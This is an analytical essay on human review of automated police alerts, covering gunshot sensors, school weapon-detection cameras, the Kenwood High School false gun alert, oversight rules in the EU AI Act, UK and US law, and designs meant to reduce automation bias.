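A shooter can drive off before the police arrive. A revolver keeps its spent cartridge cases, and when someone fires another type of gun from a car, the cases may land on the seat. Officers can also search a dark pavement for 20 minutes and miss a case.

The share of alerts that are real therefore depends on how often real gunfire leaves evidence that officers find. Let *c* be the share of alerts that lead to such evidence, and *r* the share of real gunfire that does. If false alarms never lead to any, the share of alerts that are real is:

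*c* ÷ *r*

In Chicago, officers found evidence after 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome (*c*). If officers find evidence after half of all real gunfire, 22% of these alerts were real. If they find evidence after only a fifth of real gunfire, 55% of the alerts were real. The audits do not establish how often officers find evidence after real gunfire (*r*), so they cannot establish the system's accuracy.

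SoundThinking responded to the Chicago findings by saying that its system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). If 97% of Chicago's alerts were real gunfire, officers found evidence of a gun crime after only about 11% of those real alerts. That is possible, but it would mean that even correct alerts rarely led to anything the police could use. Independent testers could check the company's figure by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places, then counting how many of each the reviewers accepted as gunfire.

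The company replied that the New York audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reports. The objection has merit, because a rare benefit could still be important. If one alert in 500 had led Chicago police to a wounded person whom nobody had reported, they would have found about 100 such people in 17 months, but the share of alerts with evidence would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points.

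Neither audit could measure such a benefit, because neither compared similar areas with and without the microphones. A proper evaluation would follow both kinds of area before and after installation, recording how soon officers reached victims, how many cartridge cases they recovered, and whether shootings fell. The audits are good evidence that most alerts sent officers to places where they confirmed nothing, but they are several years old, and the software may have improved since.

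### Cameras that look for guns

Weapon detection cameras give the reviewer a picture instead of a sound. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates the likelihood of a threat, and that the company's monitoring staff review any alert above a set threshold before school security personnel receive it. The company says more than 600 schools use the system.

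Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced camera-based gun detection in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by the following spring. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that staff had received thousands of alerts and that fewer than 1% required alerting the police, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes this as more than 99% "false positives". The two descriptions differ slightly, because an alert triggered by a toy gun is an understandable match even if it doesn't require police.

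A lawyer suing the county says there are 12 false alerts a day. If that is right, a typical school has one about every two weeks, so both the principal and the central safety office should have time to look at them.

The scanners at the doors of 27 high schools in neighbouring Baltimore raise far more alarms. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that the scanners, made by Evolv, screen 14,000 entries a day and that about 30% trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts every morning, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink cans. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

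Anyone who checks thousands of bags and finds laptops will come to expect another laptop, so automation bias can turn into its opposite. But a wrong alert at the door usually just delays a student briefly while someone looks in a bag. Omnilert's alerts are much rarer, but one can bring armed officers to the school.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating crisps, and Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

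Under the county's procedure, staff in the school system's central safety department review each alert and validate or cancel it. They notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and others receive the same alerts "for awareness purposes". The table follows the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event | Minutes since cancellation |
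|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert | – |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police review the alert and cancel it | 0 |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | 11 |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | 17 |

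According to the lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers allegedly made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon, and one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

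IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* also reports that, according to the complaint, the software gave the match a confidence of 90% and the dispatcher sent officers at 7:21. No court has ruled on the students' allegations.

The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as he held something near his hip, not to the crisp packet itself. This explanation does not make the alert more useful, because most people outside a school are holding something.

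### Which review failed

Several people looked at the alert before the police arrived, and they reached different conclusions. According to the complaint, a reviewer at Omnilert approved the image and passed it on. The reviewer was wrong about the object, but Omnilert said in a statement quoted in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that it sends on anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome".

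The county's reviewers reached the right decision in about two minutes. They had a clear question, a picture they could use to answer it, and the authority to cancel the alert. Kenwood is therefore a poor example of a machine moving too fast for human review.

The principal also looked at the alert, opening it in a text message, following a link to the video and enlarging the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation notice only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

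The lawsuit alleges that she overrode the cancellation, while officials say she did not know about it. The county has to decide who may overrule its safety office if she knew, or fix how it delivers cancellations if she did not. Either way, her call bypassed the official procedure. The safety office controlled its own calls to the police, but anyone else who had received the alert could start a response by telephone.

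The alert also lost information as it was passed on. It began as a possible object on a camera, which three people had examined and dismissed. By the time officers arrived, they were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who hears only those words cannot tell that the report came from software or that anyone has cancelled it.

Fifteen people received the original notification, ten of them from the police department. The students' lawyer asks why none of the ten told the officers on their way to the school. The suit also alleges that those officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. If so, they missed a check that would have taken a few seconds. Sending the alert to more people gave more of them a chance to react, but nobody was responsible for making sure the patrol knew the outcome.

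Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the system because the software looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. As with PredPol, leaving race out of the inputs does not rule out bias. The county could test for it by comparing each group's false alerts with the number of students in that group whom the cameras film. Even if the test found no bias, it would not answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

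### Calling officers back

A cancellation protects people only if it reaches those who are about to act. Let *r* be the time reviewers need, *d* the time their decision takes to reach the officers, and *t* the time between the alert and the officers' arrival. The cancellation arrives in time if:

*r* + *d* < *t*

At Kenwood, *r* was 2 minutes and *t* was 19, which left 17 minutes to deliver the message. Halving the review time would have left 18, but neither margin helps if the message never reaches the patrol. Slower or more careful review would not have helped either, because the reviewers had already made the right decision.

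The simplest remedy would have been for the school's officer or the dispatcher to call the safety office before sending a patrol and ask whether the alert was still active. If they feared that a gunman might be about to shoot, they could have sent the patrol at once, called while it was on the road, and radioed the answer to the officers. The drive took at least two minutes, even if the complaint's dispatch time is right. A department can therefore respond quickly and still use the reviewers' findings, as long as someone can reach the officers before they get out of their cars.

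Another option is to withhold the alert from everyone else until a reviewer has approved it. The founder of VOLT AI, a competitor of Omnilert, claims that an incident like Kenwood's would not happen with his system. According to The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, he said that a person decides whether a threat is real before the school or an emergency dispatcher hears of it. But a reviewer at Omnilert had reportedly approved the Kenwood image, so an early check helps only if the reviewer rejects the false alert.

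At Kenwood, holding the alert until the county's own staff had reviewed it would have worked, because the principal would never have received it. But holding alerts would also delay the response to a real gun by about two minutes. Fewer than one alert in 100 needs the police, so the delay would seldom matter, but in a school shooting people could die because of it. A school could avoid the delay by sending the alert to everyone at once and showing its current status on the picture itself, so that anyone who enlarged the image after a cancellation would see the word "cancelled".

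The inspector general's recommendations partly address this. They include reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and training senior school staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted them and says it retrained administrators and police in November 2025. Fewer recipients would mean fewer people who could restart a cancelled response, but none of these measures ensures that an officer who is already driving learns of the cancellation. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The police dispatcher therefore has to be the one who can recall a patrol, and needs to know the alert's status.

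Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". According to a press release from Omnilert (2026), a verified alert can lock doors, sound alarms and notify first responders. After a cancellation, the software could help reverse actions it had started itself, for example by unlocking the doors, but it cannot call back a patrol that someone else requested by telephone, as happened at Kenwood.

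Recalling officers is also risky, because a reviewer may cancel an alert about a real gun. Officers should therefore be told why an alert was cancelled. Three people seeing a bag of crisps in the picture would justify turning back, but a picture too blurred to judge would be a reason to keep going and watch from a distance before approaching anyone.

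## Laws and designs meant to keep human review effective

The staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert had the authority to cancel it, but no rule required the dispatcher to check with them before sending a patrol. Laws on human review differ in who must check the machine's output, whether they check it before or after the police act, and what they can do about a mistake. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for the check.

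| Rule | Who reviews | When | Reviewer's power | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (live facial recognition) | A judge or independent authority | Before use, or afterwards in an emergency | Refuse or end the use | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems) | Competent staff, two of them for a biometric match unless the law exempts police | During use, and before anyone acts on a biometric match | Ignore, reverse or stop the system | December 2027 |
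| EU AI Act, Article 26 (retrospective searches) | A judge or administrative authority | Before use, or on a request within 48 hours | Refuse or end the use | December 2027 |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | The police force | After an automated decision | Intervene | May 2018 |
| UK Data Protection Act, sections 50A–50D | The police force | During the decision or afterwards | Reconsider the decision | February 2026 |
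| US federal memo M-25-21 | Trained staff of federal agencies | During use | Intervene | April 2025 |
| Washington State's facial recognition law | A trained person | Not specified | Change the decision | July 2021 |
| Virginia's number-plate law | The officer | Before the stop | Not make the stop | July 2025 |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Article 14, its main rule on oversight, requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

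The design must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak, because the students in Skitka's study knew the aid could make mistakes and still followed most of its wrong prompts.

Article 14 is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can exempt the police if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the two-person check without mentioning this exemption, so it makes the protection sound stronger than it is.

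Even where the check applies, it need not take long. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delays. One of the two people can be the operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. These entries would not show whether the second person looked at the picture.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, lets police use live facial recognition in public places for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours. If the request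 is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

The judge reviews the plan to use the cameras, not the matches they produce. A necessary and proportionate deployment could still match a man to his brother, as happened to Shaun Thompson in London. A separate rule in Article 5 protects people who are wrongly matched by barring police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect solely because of the system's output. Arresting someone without any further check would break this rule, but it is less clear whether a five-minute stop would.

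Article 5 also bans software that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires police running a retrospective search for a particular suspect to request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. But they need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was roughly of this second kind, since the police had footage of a theft and wanted to identify the person in it.

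Article 26 also forbids adverse decisions based solely on a retrospective match. Detroit's police could have argued that they also had a line-up, although it depended on the same poor picture. A rule against relying "solely" on software therefore also needs to require that the other evidence be independent of the software.

Users of high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and "necessary support". A court could read "support" to include enough time, but the article does not mention time. The Act's 24-hour and 48-hour limits restrict how late the police can ask for approval, but do not slow them down before they act.

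### Which duties apply now

The rules on live facial recognition in Article 5 of the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. Enforcement of the Act's prohibitions began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind police. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to the National Law Review, the rules' start date for law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

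The duties apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a face-search tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the new duties apply.

These duties may not apply at all to some of the alarms that lead police to send armed officers. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric identification and several police tools for profiling people or assessing evidence, but it does not name gunshot sensors, weapon-detection cameras or ordinary number-plate readers.

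### When a person's involvement counts

Older European rules regulate the decision rather than the technology. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, reproduced in *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National law can authorise exceptions, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

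The rule on solely automated decisions has little effect on an alert that an officer formally approves, because the police can say that the officer made the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. The rule's reach therefore largely depends on whether an officer who confirms every alert counts as making a decision.

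The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions by police in the Data Protection Act 2018. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act does not define "meaningful". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the British public sector, says that review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

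The new rules set a clearer test and also give police more freedom. Previously, police could not make a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it. That restriction now covers only decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometrics, and explicit consent can also lift it. For other such decisions, police must tell the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

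Police can skip these safeguards when they need to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, as long as someone reconsiders the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable". That can correct a wrong database entry, but it comes too late for a person who has already spent half an hour in handcuffs.

Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify what counts as meaningful involvement. The regulations could require that reviewers have enough time and evidence, or they could accept a quick click of approval as sufficient.

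A European case suggests another way to deal with people who review decisions in name only. Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the EU's highest court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. The case concerned general data protection law, not the police directive. If a court applied the same reasoning to police, a face match that officers almost always accepted might count as an automated decision, even though an officer made the arrest.

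### American rules

The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies such as the FBI. It lists several police uses as presumed "high-impact", including identifying suspects and forecasting crime. Agencies had a year to either stop using such systems or adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, operator training, and suitable human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice. The memo does not bind city police departments, which carry out most American policing.

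State laws therefore matter more in everyday policing, and they vary widely. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of facial recognition decisions with legal effects. It defines this as review by a trained person with authority to alter the decision, so a reviewer could satisfy the definition by looking at one blurred photograph for two seconds. The same law forbids officers to treat a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the evidence they need for an arrest. Maryland has a similar restriction, but it covers only facial recognition and would not have helped the boys at Kenwood.

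Under Virginia's law on number-plate readers, an alert alone does not justify a stop. The officer must first either develop independent suspicion or confirm that the plate or the vehicle's features match the database entry. A similar rule would have required Sergeant Kim to do this before he stopped Denise Green in San Francisco. A specific check is easier to enforce than a general duty of oversight, because a court can ask whether the officer read the plate. It would not catch an outdated list, though, because the plate would still match the entry.

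### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that such policies can do harm. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that people keep the discretion to overrule the software, and some require meaningful human involvement.

He first claims that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, they follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and their own biases affect which advice they override. A policy that lets an officer overrule a face match depends on her being able to tell which matches are wrong.

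The second claim is that the policies can make flawed systems easier to adopt and shift responsibility away from the people who chose them. Suppose a police force wants software that residents consider unreliable. The force promises that an officer will check every result, which seems to answer the objection, so the city buys the software. When the officer misses an error, the force can blame her for failing to follow the policy.

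*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise because people trust accurate systems more and then detect fewer of their failures. It criticises Article 14 of the Act for not addressing this. London's figures on live facial recognition are consistent with the argument, but the numbers are small, and wrong stops still seem to have become rarer.

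Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. For example, a police force would have to test whether its officers catch wrong face matches before buying face recognition software, instead of assuming that training would be enough.

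### Why keep the rules anyway

People do catch errors in some real systems. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child maltreatment hotline where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they could question a score that did not fit. Kenwood's reviewers could likewise answer the question by looking at a picture.

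These cases suggest that people can oversee algorithms when they have evidence the software lacks or has misread, and enough time to use it. An officer comparing two similar faces lacks both the evidence and the time.

Rules on human review also give people legal rights. If a law requires an officer to read the plate, a driver can sue when the officer fails to, and the police force has to keep someone with the authority to release the driver. If lawmakers repealed the rule because officers often review alerts badly, police would be free to act on every alert automatically. A wrong match would then do more harm to the person identified, and nothing in Green's evidence suggests that the software would improve.

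Green's strongest point is that a police force that relies on human review to justify a system should have to show how many errors its reviewers catch. Lawmakers can require this evidence while keeping officers' power to reject a match.

### Getting reviewers to use their own judgement

A reviewer who must give written reasons has to look for some. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a related idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the article that Vagle cited for his 75% figure. Students on a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A police manager who holds operators accountable only for how fast they clear alerts has no reason to expect the same benefit.

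Effective review also depends on which decisions staff have to explain. In Avon and Somerset, frontline staff had to record their reasons only when they departed from the model, so agreeing with it was easier. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, suggests that this is a serious problem. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A force should therefore require a reason for every decision, including agreement, with at least one fact that did not come from the software.

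Another way to make a reviewer think is to delay the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) called such methods "cognitive forcing" in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. These groups relied on wrong suggestions less than people who immediately received a suggestion with an explanation.

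The designs helped participants more if they enjoy demanding mental work. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a department that chose its software by asking officers which version they liked would probably choose one that leaves more errors uncaught.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tried the same approach with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animals' X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first did not lengthen the task, which suggests that this design may need little extra time when the reviewers are trained.

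The idea has to be adapted for police alerts, because an alert is itself the machine's answer, and an operator can't judge a match before knowing that there is one. The software could instead show her the passer-by beside five photographs from the watchlist, without marking the one it had chosen, and let her answer "none of these". If she always picked a photograph at random, she would agree with the software only a fifth of the time. However, comparing five faces takes longer than comparing one, and she may not have enough time when the person is walking past a camera.

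A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong matches and either can block a match. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16% of wrong matches (0.4 × 0.4), but if the second always follows the first, they still miss 40%. Two independent reviewers also reject more correct matches than one. If each wrongly rejects 5%, together they reject almost 10%.

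Skitka's experiment with pairs of students found no significant benefit from adding a second person. A department that wants a second reviewer to help should hide the first reviewer's answer from them and give them a different source, such as the court record instead of the photograph.

### Protecting time and finding failures

A cap on alerts gives reviewers time for each check, which the laws do not guarantee. If each check needs 45 seconds, a limit of 60 alerts an hour per reviewer takes up 45 minutes and leaves 15 for bursts of alerts and rest. The department still has to decide what happens to alerts above the cap. It should send reviewers the most urgent alerts first and record the rest so that it can later find out what it missed.

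Planted test cases address people's tendency to miss what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained a tool and 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A police force could likewise insert wrong matches into an operator's queue and count how many the operator accepts.

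There is some evidence that people check a computer's advice more carefully after seeing it make errors. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were still at some risk of following a wrong one. The experiment was small, and the task was very different from policing.

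Tests with planted errors also measure operators' performance, which Green's proposal requires. If an operator catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true rate probably lies between about 50% and 70%. An operator who handles 14 alerts a day might need months to see 100 planted errors, so a force may have to pool results across its staff. If an operator accepts a planted match, the system must intercept it before it reaches a patrol.

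The length of any delay should depend on how easily the police can undo the action. Let *q* be the probability that an alert is wrong, *c* the share of wrong alerts that a check catches, *H* the harm of acting on a wrong alert, and *L* the harm that waiting does when the alert is right. A check before acting is worthwhile if:

*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

*H* is usually small for a drone launch, so the police should launch first and check the alert while the drone is in the air. *H* is large for a forced entry or a drawn gun, so waiting is justified unless *L* is large too. If the check cannot catch the error, *c* is zero and the delay achieves nothing. The formula also leaves out a drawback of checking, which is that the reviewer may wrongly reject correct alerts.

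An audit comes too late for the person stopped, but it can reveal patterns that no single reviewer sees. If one in 50 accepted alerts is wrong, a random sample of 200 accepted alerts will contain four errors on average, and there is less than a 2% chance that it will contain none. Auditors also need a sample of rejected alerts to learn how often reviewers reject correct matches. They also need the outcomes of alerts, which were missing for many of Chicago's gunshot alerts. Audits by people outside the force are more useful because officers may share the reviewers' assumptions.

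### A street stop

Suppose a roadside camera matches a passing car to the list of stolen vehicles. An officer parked further along the road pulls out behind the car. She reads the plate over the radio before her screen shows the software's reading, and describes the make and colour. The dispatcher looks up the number she gives and confirms that the owner has not recovered the car. This takes 25 seconds, during which the car travels about 335 metres at 30 miles an hour.

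Because the officer follows the car while she checks, the delay does little harm. But suppose it lets one stolen car in 50 get away, one alert in ten is wrong, and the check catches 90% of the wrong ones. The formula then gives 0.1 × 0.9 × *H* > 0.9 × *L*, so *H* must be more than ten times *L*. Since *L* is a fiftieth of the harm of losing a stolen car, the check is worthwhile if holding an innocent driver at gunpoint is more than a fifth as bad as losing one, and most people would consider it far worse than that.

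The other designs supplement the officer's own reading of the plate. The dispatcher is a useful second reviewer because she works from that reading rather than the camera's output. The officer can write down her reasons after the stop, when this delays nobody. Planted alerts belong in the control room, since on the road they could lead an officer to stop a real driver. An auditor can later compare the camera's photograph with the plate the officer reported to identify anyone who simply repeated the software's reading.

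### An emergency call

Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed and isn't breathing. Software mistranscribes "she's gone" as "she's got a gun" and flags a weapon. The police arrive after four minutes and the ambulance after six, but ambulance crews in this town wait around the corner when there may be a weapon. The officers expect a gun and don't declare the house safe until the ninth minute, so the paramedics are delayed by three minutes.

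According to a widely used estimate from the American Heart Association, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation. If the husband doesn't know how to help her, the three minutes lost to the false alert could lower his wife's chance of survival by 20% to 30%. Holding every vehicle at its station for a 20-second check would lower it by only 2% or 3%, but the dispatcher can avoid even that delay by sending the patrol and the ambulance immediately and having someone check the alert while they drive.

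A second call taker replays the recording without seeing the transcript, while the first keeps the husband on the line, tells him how to give chest compressions, and asks whether anyone in the house has a weapon. His answer is better evidence than rereading the transcript, and takes only a few seconds. The dispatcher then radios both crews that the alert came from software and that neither the recording nor the caller supports it. She has more than three minutes to do this before the first officer arrives.

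The check could be wrong. If the husband is lying or the second call taker mishears him, the paramedics might walk into danger. But the patrol arrives two minutes before them, so the officers can enter first and look around without delaying the ambulance.
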